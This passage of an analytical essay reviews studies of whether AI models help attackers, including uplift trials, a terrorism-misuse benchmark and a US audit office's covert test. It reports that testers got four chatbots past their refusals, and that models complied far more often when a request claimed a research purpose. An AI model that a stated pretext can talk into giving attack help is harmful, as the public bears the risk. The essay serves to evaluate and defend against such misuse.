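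Assigning models at random evens out differences between teams only when there are many teams. One of the four internet-only teams spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario. The teams with a model did better on average in that scenario but worse in the other three. That one team may therefore account for the models' best result.

The judges also scored only written plans. A plan that looks sound on paper may fail in the laboratory, and a real group could correct a poor plan along the way. No one can convert points on the scale into u, the rise in an attacker's chance of success. Moving from 2 to 3 might not change that chance at all if both plans are hopeless, but moving from 6 to 7 might change it a lot.

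In the report, Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". RAND's publicity was less careful. A newsletter item, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), described existing models as incapable of helping with such an attack. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes RAND's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack", which on its own suggests that the question is settled.

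### RAND's own information hazard

RAND's trial produced 15 attack plans, which experts ranked. The teams worked on a protected network and used no classified information. The published report leaves out the plans. It includes excerpts from four conversations with the models, but RAND cut them short and reworded the requests to hide how the teams had got past safeguards. RAND also withheld the models' names to avoid giving a misleading impression of any one product, so outsiders cannot repeat the trial with the same models or learn whose safeguards worked better.

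The excerpts are harder to defend. Mouton and colleagues chose them from the more problematic answers and justified printing them by saying that similar information was already online. But choosing the worst answers out of many also shows readers where to look, as Bostrom's idea of an attention hazard suggests. Examples help readers judge what the researchers meant by troubling text, but a general description and a severity rating would have given policymakers most of what they needed.

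The reviewers included two AI researchers, a former head of operational testing at the US Department of Defense and the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman. Several RAND managers also checked the text. The acknowledgements identify none of these reviewers as a biologist and mention no separate review for hazards. A biologist would have been most likely to notice a sentence that revealed too much.

### Later trials of planning and knowledge

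The RAND result is now out of date, because current models are far more capable than those of summer 2023. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, another early trial, found weak evidence in the other direction. It compared GPT-4 plus the internet with the internet alone, using 100 participants. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of experts' answers by 0.88 and of students' answers by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. If the model had mainly helped amateurs, the students should have gained more than the experts.

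Researchers have since measured AI's effect on written plans, answers to difficult questions and laboratory work, and have called all of these effects "uplift". Their results are easier to reconcile when treated as measurements of different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term for such studies because it does not specify the design, the quantity being estimated or the direction of the effect.

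The closest successor to the RAND trial is much larger. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an unreleased model on plans involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers came from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. They recruited 527 non-experts and divided them into three groups:

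- one planned with the model from the start;
- one planned with only the internet;
- one planned with only the internet on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second.

The study measures help with writing a plan separately from help with improving one. Gupta and colleagues call the study a randomised trial, but in describing how they formed the groups, they mention only an effort to balance experience with language models. Sixty-seven experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

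The model counted as giving "material" uplift only if at least one score rose by 10% of its scale or more and the rise was statistically significant. Both conditions had to hold for writing plans and for improving them. The researchers also adjusted for the number of comparisons they made. Without such an adjustment, ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time if the model had no effect.

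The model met this standard for one of the four types of weapon. Amazon then added training against the problem, updated its content moderation and repeated the test. The model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Naming a model's most dangerous subject could guide an attacker, but Amazon had fixed its model before the paper appeared. The warning may still be useful to someone with a different model with the same weakness.

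AI can make a much larger difference on questions that people can answer at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The study was only partly randomised, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI.

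The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so some of the novices' success may have come from passing on the model's answer. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

### Trials in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested hands-on laboratory work rather than work at a computer. In the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions to complete laboratory tasks that served as a safe stand-in for making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half also had leading language models with the safety classifiers switched off. Refusals are therefore a less likely explanation for the result than they were in RAND's trial.

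Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI (6.6%; p = 0.759). Despite its size, the trial could have detected only a large effect because so few people finished. Given five successes without AI, at least 13 people with AI would have had to finish for the difference to be significant, which is more than two and a half times the success rate without it.

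The partial results were more favourable to AI. Participants with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, but it makes the fivefold rise that Vaccaro and colleagues used as an example look unlikely for those models and tasks. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source.

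*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Three of the five with AI completed a common, harmless procedure at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. Even if AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. The second attempts add little evidence, partly because experts helped people who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that three internet users had succeeded by the end, but the results they describe add up to two.

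The researchers argue that uplift studies should describe how AI helps people instead of pursuing statistical significance. This is sensible for a group of ten, and they did notice that an earlier version of the AI system kept telling people to press a red button that did not exist. But a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how large the effect is, which detailed observation of a few people cannot show.

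AI made a large difference to the novices in Zhang's study and little to the people in Hong's trial, though both groups used models from roughly the same period. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This fits the view that attackers lack practical skill more than knowledge, but it is not the whole explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the transcripts from Hong's trial in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models' advice has since become more accurate, so people repeating the trial with current models might do better.

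Brent and McKelvey (2025) raise a further challenge in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published on RAND's own website. They argue that safety assessments overestimate the need for hands-on skill as a barrier. Their historical example of an attacker who overcame technical difficulties shows that this barrier can fail, but not how often it does.

### How developers have used the results

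Anthropic's judgement has changed along with its results. Gupta and colleagues, who compared earlier studies, report that a 2024 trial with 30 experts found no significant uplift from Claude 3. In 2025 the company ran trials with only eight to ten people per group and measured an uplift of 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues note that evidence from Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to place Opus 4 under a stricter safety level.

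Anthropic was right not to wait for a larger trial. A developer that runs small trials and acts only on statistically significant results will rarely act, however dangerous its model is. A non-significant result does not show that u is zero, and in the earlier test for using an attacker model, even a small u can matter if the possible harm is very large.

In November 2026 the AI company Reflection instead compared two AI models, to find out what its new model, Beam, would add when people could already use Kimi K3, a Chinese model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 20 novices planned with one model or the other. The result was not significant, and Reflection treated it as one piece of evidence in its decision about releasing Beam. One person supplied about 85% of the Kimi group's total score. If that group had ten members, removing that person would cut its average from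 about 6.6 to 1.1.

Comparing a new model with an existing one is reasonable when attackers can already use the existing one, but small increases can add up. If ten successive models each raised performance by 10% over the one before, every developer could call its own contribution minor, although the ten together would raise performance to about 2.6 times the original level.

Control groups that do not use AI are also becoming harder to find. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such evaluations, notes that search engines now include AI and that participants can use a chatbot after hours. Either would make the two groups more alike and hide some of the uplift. Researchers can block AI tools during sessions, as Hong and colleagues did, but then they are comparing the model with an internet without AI, which fewer and fewer people use.

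All of these trials concern weapons that terrorists rarely use. Mouton and colleagues found that only 36 of the 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded over 50 years involved a biological weapon. The former Boko Haram fighters described help with ordinary operations, which none of these trials measured. An automated comparison of AI models with web search could cover such planning more cheaply than a trial with hundreds of volunteers, but it would not test whether people can understand and use the answers.

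## A benchmark for terrorist misuse of AI models

Tech Against Terrorism, the London non-profit that tracks attackers' use of AI, has built a cheaper test than a trial with volunteers. Its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark lets people compare AI models by giving each one a standard set of requests that a terrorist might make. It grades the answers and compares them with what a web search finds. The organisation paid for the benchmark itself and published the first results on 1 July 2026.

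Tech Against Terrorism's launch statement, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), presents the benchmark as the first built specifically for terrorist and violent-extremist misuse. The organisation complains that government reviews of new models focus on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks and treat terrorism as secondary.

FORTRESS, a national-security benchmark from Scale Labs, already included political violence and terrorism as one of its three domains. Developers also do some testing. According to GNET, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a category of disallowed content, and Anthropic's reports for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mention it as a red-teaming scenario. Google's report for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines extremism in these reports, so readers cannot tell whether the tests covered attack planning or only propaganda.

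### Capability and willingness

Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, distinguishes a model's capability, meaning what it can do, from its willingness, meaning which requests it will fulfill and for whom. He argues that capability limits how much help an attacker could get, while willingness determines how much the attacker actually gets. He expects all leading models to have the relevant knowledge eventually, because it comes with general competence. A model that can reason like a trained chemist also has knowledge of explosives. Developers want that competence, but they can change a model's willingness from one release to the next.

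The benchmark leaves most models' safeguards in place, so it mainly measures whether models comply with harmful requests. Hong's laboratory trial switched off the models' safety classifiers and came closer to measuring how much help the models can give.

Willingness alone can be a misleading measure of safety. Suppose one model refuses 90 of 100 dangerous requests and answers the other ten with complete, accurate plans. Another refuses only 60 but answers the remaining 40 with vague generalities. The second model refuses less often but is probably safer. Tech Against Terrorism makes this point, so the benchmark also records whether an answer gave usable help beyond what a web search would find. That second measure depends partly on capability, so a small model may do well on it just because it knows less.

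### The July pilot

The pilot covered 27 models from the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Twenty-three were open-weight and four closed. The organisation has listed about 150 ways terrorists could misuse AI, and the pilot tested 26 of them. Each test was one question in English and one answer, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal. The questions came in three versions: in one the user stated a harmful purpose, in another the user stated no particular purpose, and in the third the user said they were a researcher.

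The pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses, or about 92 per model, with three or four of those for each type of misuse. If a model gave usable help in a third of its answers, the margin of error from chance alone would be about ten percentage points either way. The pilot can distinguish a very cautious model from a very permissive one, but small differences in rank could easily be due to chance.

Models refused fully in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they began with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave an attacker usable uplift. Assuming none of the full refusals did, roughly a quarter of the responses that weren't full refusals gave no usable uplift.

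A grading program that checked only the opening words of each response might count the warnings followed by help as refusals, report a refusal rate of 72%, and so overstate the models' safety. These responses also suggest that training had taught the models to recognise a dangerous request without teaching them to withhold the answer.

The overall figure of a third includes two models that other people had modified to remove refusals, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Without them, the figure would fall to about 28%, assuming that every model answered the same number of questions and that all of the modified models' compliant answers were usable. That is still high for questions that involved no attempt to trick the model.

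Anthropic's Claude ranked safest along with Falcon3, a family of small models from Abu Dhabi, and China's MiniMax was close behind. Two of the three come from developers that release open weights, which fits the organisation's conclusion that whether a model was open or closed did not explain the results.

Refusal rates varied greatly by subject. Models refused roughly 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about several other kinds of weapon. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests in some areas of planning and security. Hadley thinks developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected. These results support Brobst's complaint that AI companies neglect conventional attacks.

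The published results also create an attention hazard. Tech Against Terrorism named the weakest subjects and the lowest-ranked models, so an attacker can learn what to ask and which models to use. Naming a model may push its developer to act, and customers have an interest in knowing which models are unsafe. Amazon avoided the problem in its weapons study by fixing its model before publishing. A group that tests 27 models from many companies cannot easily wait for all of them to be fixed, and nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The developers needed the detailed results, but everyone else could have learned most of the lesson from a statement that refusals were much weaker outside the best-known subjects.

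Tech Against Terrorism describes its results as a deliberately conservative floor, because the pilot used single questions in one language and covered only some types of misuse. An attacker who rewords his question and tries again will probably get more help than the pilot measured. But models might give less help with the untested types of misuse, and a longer conversation gives a model more evidence of what the user intends. The figures are reasonable estimates for simple requests on the subjects tested, but they don't establish a minimum for terrorist use in general.

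### Comparing an answer with a web search

Hadley's team compared the models' answers with an automated web search, because the usual objection to tests like this is that the information was already on the internet. The software takes a request, runs equivalent searches and gathers what a competent person could find from public sources in a comparable time. Graders credit the model only for what its answer adds to those results. For weapons of mass destruction, they also need to consider accuracy, because a confident but wrong answer gives an attacker no uplift.

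Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public information. Nine gave at least one that was accurate and specific enough to act on.

This baseline is an improvement on red-teaming an AI model until it produces something alarming, the practice Vaccaro and colleagues criticised. But its value depends on how well the software searches. If the software misses a page that a patient person would have found, the benchmark counts information that was already easy to obtain as uplift from the model. If it searches faster and more thoroughly than most people, the baseline is too high and the benchmark understates the uplift. The organisation could check this by asking people to do a sample of the same searches by hand.

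The benchmark compares two pieces of text, so it doesn't show what anyone could do with them. It measures neither the ratio U, which compares people's performance with and without AI, nor u, the rise in an attacker's chance of success. Many people in Hong's trial did not finish the laboratory tasks even with help from capable models. The benchmark is useful for finding models whose responses reveal too much, but its "third of responses" should not go into a risk calculation as a third more successful attacks.

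Hadley also argues that the objection about search engines wrongly assumes that one decisive paragraph turns a harmless person into a dangerous one, when a model can give small pieces of help over a long conversation. This is plausible, and the former Boko Haram fighters' accounts of using AI to solve one problem after another give it some support. But the pilot cannot provide evidence for it, because it stopped after a single answer.

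### The same words from a researcher and an impostor

The pilot's most important result for defenders is that models complied more often when a request gave research as its purpose. They complied 17% of the time when the stated purpose was harmful and 42% of the time when it was research, although the technical content was the same.

Hadley sees this as a structural weakness. Safety training teaches a model to help legitimate researchers and to refuse malicious users, and these aims conflict when a user claims a research purpose. A malicious user only has to type a different reason for the request, and the model cannot check whether it is true.

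It is less clear how much an attacker gains by claiming to be a researcher. Few attackers would announce that they intend to cause harm, so the relevant comparison is with requests that state no purpose. The launch statement gives no figure for these neutral requests. If models complied with about 40% of them too, claiming to do research achieves almost nothing, and the result shows only that models comply less often when users admit harmful intent. If the neutral figure was close to 17%, the research claim itself makes models more likely to comply. Developers would need to respond differently in each case, so the figure is worth publishing.

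A security planner who wants to know how a small group might attack her site can truthfully tell a model that she is researching threats, but an attacker can type the same explanation. If the model has only their words to judge by, it must treat them alike, so training it to refuse the attacker will also make it refuse the planner.

The table applies the pilot's two compliance rates to an invented example in which 10,000 people make such a request and ten of them are attackers.

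| Share of requests the model answers | Genuine researchers helped | Attackers helped |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | About 4,196 | 4.2 |
| 17% | About 1,698 | 1.7 |

The stricter model refuses 2.5 more attackers and about 2,500 more researchers, or 999 researchers for each attacker. Making the model even stricter would not improve that ratio, because it depends only on the mix of people asking. The proportion of attackers could rise once they learned that claiming a research purpose worked.

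Whether 999 refusals are too many depends on what the refused answer contains. Most people would accept them to keep one attacker from getting accurate instructions for killing hundreds of people. They would be much harder to justify for a general account of how armed groups choose targets, which gives an attacker little and is what a new analyst needs. A developer would therefore do better to base the limit on the content of the answer than on the reason for the request. To treat the planner and the impostor differently, the developer needs information from outside the conversation, such as proof of who holds the account.

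The benchmark does not measure how much refusals hinder defenders. It treats every request as harmful, including those with a stated research purpose, so a model that refused everything would appear perfectly safe. FORTRESS, from Scale Labs, is better in this respect because it scores each model on both the risk in its answers and how often it refuses harmless requests. Lower scores are better, so a model cannot do well on both by refusing everything.

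Even FORTRESS does not fully capture the planner's difficulty, because her request is the same one an attacker would make and so is not plainly harmless. Researchers could measure how much safeguards hinder security planners by collecting questions from the planners' own work, recording how many the models refuse, and asking the planners whether a less detailed answer would have been enough. If it usually would, developers could tighten their safeguards without hindering defenders much.

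### The October run

The benchmark's next reported run was much larger. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reported on 9 October that the organisation had tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests, some of which opened with the user plainly stating that they were a terrorist. Three in five models failed, either by scoring less than 90 out of 100 or by giving at least one full and specific answer on causing mass casualties.

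A single answer is therefore enough to fail a model that otherwise scores 99. Such a strict rule makes sense because an attacker can keep asking and may need only one good answer. But it also makes a model's chance of failing depend on the number of questions. Suppose a model gives a complete answer to one in every 200 requests about mass-casualty attacks. It has about a 22% chance of failing if the test includes 50 such requests and about a 78% chance if it includes 300.

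The failure rate also depends on which models are tested. All the models stripped of their refusals failed, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026). If 30 of the 130 models had been of that kind, they would account for 30 of the 78 failures, and fewer than half of the others would have failed. The rise from "a third" in July to "three in five" in October doesn't show that models became more dangerous, because the two runs covered different models and the first figure is a share of answers while the second is a share of models.

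The October report found no evidence that extremist groups were using the tested models, apart from one extremist chatbot. This is hard to reconcile with the organisation's own tracker, which includes attackers who used ChatGPT, unless the finding covers only the versions tested or the modified models. In Goldstein and Sastry's terms, the benchmark provides evidence of plausibility and some evidence of performance, but evidence of observed use has to come from other sources.

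Meta and Hugging Face did not challenge the scores in their replies. Meta said that it evaluates its models for safety and that its policies prohibit harmful or illegal use. Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, said that it moderates content that breaks its rules, but warned that some of the report's recommendations could harm open research, according to The Express Tribune. Prohibiting harmful use does little to answer evidence that a model helps with it. Hugging Face's concern is more substantial, because the recommendations included restrictions on distributing modified models, and people modify models for many legitimate reasons.

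### Who checks the graders?

Deciding whether an answer gives usable uplift takes judgement. In its launch statement, Tech Against Terrorism does not say who the graders were, whether they were people or AI systems, or how often they agreed. These details could change how much confidence the headline figure deserves. Suppose only a quarter of responses really gave usable help. If the graders missed 5% of those and wrongly counted 10% of the rest, they would report 31%, close to the published third.

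A high rate of agreement could be misleading. Two graders who each marked a third of the responses at random would agree 56% of the time, so agreement of 60% would be barely better than chance. The graders should not know which model wrote an answer, in case a company's reputation influences them. Amazon's study took a similar precaution.

The launch statement sensibly omits the prompts and model answers. The pilot must have left the organisation with roughly 800 answers that its own graders considered useful to an attacker. If the graders were right, that collection is more dangerous than RAND's 15 plans. Keeping the prompts secret also prevents developers from training their models to refuse only those questions. But without the prompts, outsiders cannot tell whether the questions were as dangerous as the headline implies. Hadley wants such benchmarks to be open enough for others to criticise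 their methods.

Independent reviewers could regrade a random sample of 200 responses under secure conditions and publish only how often their judgements matched the original grades. If the true rate was 80%, this sample would measure it to within about six percentage points. The reviewers could also confirm that the web searches were thorough, without revealing what the software had searched for.

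### The chatbot test by CCDH and CNN

In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN published a simpler test of ten popular chatbots. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* explains that they modelled the scenarios on American and European attacks and hinted at the users' motives.

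Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, and two helped almost every time. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in most cases. Claude also tried to dissuade the user in 76% of its responses, which a benchmark that scores only refusal and uplift would not count. Claude did well in both tests even though they used different questions, which is some evidence that the tests measure a real difference between models.

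The hints make this test more like a real conversation. In one exchange quoted by Gizmodo, a chatbot refused an apparently ordinary question because of the pattern in the user's previous ones. The July pilot could not have detected this ability because each of its questions stood alone. The CCDH test also has a limitation, since the published accounts include no comparison with a search engine. A search would also have found some of the help, such as maps, so the test is better evidence that chatbots will help attackers than that they provide uplift.

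According to Gizmodo, OpenAI and Google objected that newer models had already replaced the ones tested, while Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes. OpenAI's objection is a good reason not to use the March figures to describe its current products, but it does not show that the figures were wrong when the researchers collected them. A company that releases models every few months could raise the same objection to any outside test. The best response is to run the test again on the new models, which is much easier with a benchmark that has fixed rules than with a one-off investigation.

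Neither test covers what a company does after its model answers. Security Management reports that OpenAI banned the account of the person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, but she opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI had not told the police because it judged that the account showed no credible and imminent plan. The family of a wounded child is suing the company and alleges that ChatGPT helped with the attack. A company may miss a dangerous user even if its model refuses every dangerous request, or notice one even if its model answers too freely. Testers would need the companies' cooperation to measure how well they detect and respond to such users.

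The Christchurch Call Foundation and Digital Public Square are developing a benchmark that uses whole conversations. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes using AI systems to help simulate exchanges in which, for example, a user glorifies terrorist attacks, and assessing how chatbots respond. This could test Hadley's claim that small pieces of help add up. But a simulated user is also an attacker model, and if it reveals its intentions more readily than real extremists do, the benchmark will overstate how well chatbots recognise those intentions.

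## The US audit office's covert test of four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, tested four chatbots using human investigators instead of simulated users. The investigators used the finished products for up to 12 hours without telling the developers. Unlike Tech Against Terrorism's single questions, the test therefore covered what happens when a user keeps asking for dangerous help and the company's safeguards respond.

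Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security and cause economic harm. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is dated 16 October, and GAO released it on 18 November as report GAO-27-108814.

### One run on each platform

GAO chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok because usage statistics showed they were the four most popular generative AI platforms as of April 2026. After talking to experts, it chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and tested each platform once.

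Because GAO assigned the scenarios at random, it could not pick the one most likely to make a given platform look bad. But unlike RAND's trial, the test had no group working without AI.

All four platforms produced an attack plan in under 12 hours, though GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. In every test, safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators bypassed them each time with techniques that GAO calls common.

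FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that representatives of one company discussed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO. They said that a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to redirections towards something less harmful. None of these categories seems to include dangerous answers, but Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, says the investigators got the information they were after.

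Both accounts could be true. Three dangerous answers out of 300 would barely change a benchmark score, but they might be enough for an attacker. Answers that look harmless one at a time can also add up to a plan, as Hadley argued when he defended the benchmark. A benchmark that graded these responses separately might have given the chatbot an excellent score.

Kevin Walsh told FedScoop that current technology cannot work out the motive behind a question. That may be true of a single question, but the company has much more evidence about the motive of a user who has been refused about a hundred times. Suspending such a user sooner might do more good than making the model slightly more likely to refuse each request.

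### Checking whether the plans would work

GAO first agreed with experts on which parts of the plans it could safely check. It then used research, surveillance and interviews to judge whether they would work. Its experts included the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). They confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect.

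Investigators also visited sites and found mistakes in the plans. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, an Associated Press story, reports that roads were in the wrong place in one case and that a physical obstacle would have caused difficulty in another. GAO still judged all four plans sufficient to carry out an attack. An attacker who scouted the site would probably notice such mistakes too, but someone might notice him scouting.

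These checks went further than those in most tests of AI models. RAND's judges, for instance, only read the plans. The GAO experts' approval shows that the four plans were good enough to be dangerous. But the experts had no plans written without AI for comparison, so their approval doesn't show that AI made the plans better.

### What four runs can show

GAO's test is strong evidence that this kind of help was available, and it established what Goldstein and Sastry call plausibility. One success is enough to show that a platform's safeguards can fail against a determined user, and GAO succeeded on all four platforms. The developers did not know about the test, so they could not have prepared for it.

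The test did not establish how often such attempts succeed. Even if each platform had only a 47% chance of giving an investigator a workable plan, all four would do so about 5% of the time. The evidence about any one platform is much weaker, since a single success could easily come from a platform that usually doesn't provide a workable plan. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), an automated comparison of news coverage, notes that the audit office's report describes its sample as not statistically significant.

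The testers were also professional investigators. GAO warns that generative AI empowers less-skilled people by filling gaps in their knowledge. That may well be true, but testing it would require less-skilled testers. ABC News mentions a case with a different outcome. In September 2026, an AI company disclosed that users in Yemen had tried to build missiles with its model's help and failed.

According to the web page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information was not new, but the platforms assembled it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. The test had no comparison group, so the time saved is an estimate. It is believable, since chatbots save time on most kinds of research, but it doesn't show how much an attacker gains from finishing his research early.

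A chatbot may help an attacker by leaving other people less time to notice him. As an example with invented numbers, an attacker might run a 3% risk of discovery each week and need eight weeks for research and ten for other preparations. He would have about a 58% chance of finishing undiscovered. If a chatbot cut the research to a day, his chance would rise to about 73%. If every undiscovered attack succeeded, U would be about 1.3 and u about 0.16, a large increase even though he learned nothing new.

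The true figure could be much smaller, because reading at home is probably the part of a plot that other people are least likely to notice. Using a chatbot could even make that part more noticeable, if the company that runs it sees the requests and reports them.

GAO could have measured some of the difference with four more teams. They could have spent 12 hours on the same scenarios with only a search engine, and the experts could have judged all eight plans without knowing which ones involved AI. If the four AI plans had passed and the other four had failed, chance alone would produce that split only one time in 70. If one of the search-engine plans had also passed, the figure would be one in 14, which is too high to be convincing. A comparison this small could have detected only a very large effect, but GAO's claim about hours instead of months implies one.

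Hassan concluded from the report that a terrorist could get a concrete attack plan from an AI platform in less than 12 hours, which the test supports. She also concluded that a major attack planned with AI will eventually happen unless Congress acts. She may be right, but that depends on how many people want to attack, what else stops them and whether they would have managed without AI, none of which GAO tested.

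### The companies' replies

In a letter to GAO quoted by Mascaro, Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester who misrepresents the purpose of a request can get harmful content from an AI system. It said it took the finding seriously but could not verify it. According to FedScoop, Anthropic also said it layers its protections because it assumes any single one can fail, and it disputed the comparison between models.

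The audit office reasonably objects to comparing the models. It tested two platforms on one scenario and two on the other, and Tech Against Terrorism's July pilot found that refusal rates varied greatly by subject, so a platform could look worse than another because of its scenario. The main finding, that every platform produced a plan, does not depend on comparing them.

Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that it works to improve safety with each release. All four companies told GAO that they had strengthened their products since the spring. These improvements are plausible, but their statements are weak evidence that the same approach would no longer work. GAO could check this most easily by repeating its tests on the current versions.

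According to The Stochastic Parrot, Kevin Walsh said the safeguards had "failed", while the written report describes them as triggered and then circumvented. Both descriptions fit, but they suggest different remedies. If a safeguard never recognises a dangerous request, the developer has to improve detection. GAO's prompts did trigger the safeguards, so the weakness came after detection. The refusals may also have helped by slowing the investigators down, and a less persistent user might have given up. GAO could have measured this effect only by running the same scenarios on versions without safeguards.

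### A similar test for police and infrastructure operators

The Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit that helps state and local governments with security, had already published a test with the same outcome as GAO's in March 2026. It reported in *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* (2026) that its analysts tried one technique for getting past safeguards on three popular platforms. They asked about several kinds of attack, including attacks on critical infrastructure and on police. All three gave detailed information on every topic.

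The analysts did their testing and research between August and December 2025, a few months before GAO's test. They too thought an attacker could probably have found the information by ordinary research. Neither organisation found that the chatbots had revealed a secret, but both worried about how easily someone could now get specific information in one place.

The Center for Internet Security also predicted, with moderate confidence, that developers are unlikely to improve safety much while keeping their models fully useful for legitimate work. GAO's success the following spring is consistent with that forecast, but a test of one technique on three platforms is too narrow to support it. In the July pilot, some models were much more cautious than others, so at least the developers of the more permissive models seem to have room for improvement. Amazon also brought its model back below its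 own danger thresholds.

GAO wrote for Congress, which can pass laws but cannot repair a particular weak point. The Center for Internet Security wrote for police, public safety officials and infrastructure operators, and urged them to update their threat assessments, monitoring and investigative techniques. An operator can follow this advice without knowing how the analysts got past the safeguards, for example by looking up what public sources reveal about her own site, removing what she controls and protecting against the rest. Police who are used to seeing weeks of research before an attack may need to rely more on later signs, such as purchases or scouting.

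The Center's public summary names no platforms and quotes no answers. Publishing the test this way is useful because it gives defenders something to act on and attackers very little, but readers have to take the result largely on trust.

### How to publish a test that produced dangerous output

GAO ended its test with four attack plans that its experts considered workable and a record of how to obtain more. It withheld the most dangerous material. The report omits the prompts and technical instructions and identifies the platforms only by letter. Its exhibits include a timeline re-created with redactions, a modified image and a simulated map. ABC News reports that GAO redacted results to prevent misuse and shared its findings with the companies on request.

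The public summary still gives the method of attack, the kind of place and how precise the suggested timing was for each platform. News stories repeated some of these details and added others from the full report. On the day of release, GAO also put out a 12-minute video about the test, so it clearly wanted a wide audience.

In the rough test from the first section, the expected harm from a leak is p × u × H. Once a government office publishes and promotes something, p is close to 1 for an attacker who takes an interest. Secrecy can no longer reduce the risk, so the office has to remove whatever would raise u. The best details to remove are those readers can easily do without.

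| Information | GAO's choice | Value for accountability | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and ways round safeguards | Withheld | High, because others could repeat the test | High |
| Full plans | Withheld | Low, given the experts' verdict | High |
| Which platform produced which plan | Withheld | Limited, with one run each | Low |
| Method, kind of place and precision of timing | Published | Low | Low, but not zero |
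| Safeguards triggered and then overcome | Published | High | Low |

The fourth row is the easiest to criticise because it places each method next to a confirmation that the plan was viable. The methods are familiar, so the summary would not help an attacker much, but a web search would not have given him the judgement of GAO's experts on a plan of that kind. Congress needed to know that the plans would work, how long they took and that the safeguards did not stop them. It could have learned all of this from a summary that described the plans only as "a bombing" and "an attack on the grid".

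Hiding the platforms' names mostly protects the companies' reputations. It does less to limit information hazards than it seems to, because all four platforms produced a plan and an attacker would gain nothing from knowing which one produced which. The anonymity also prevents customers from favouring a safer product, which would be a serious drawback if GAO had run enough tests to tell the platforms apart. GAO was right to leave the names out, because it ran each platform only once and a ranking would have been unfair and probably misleading.

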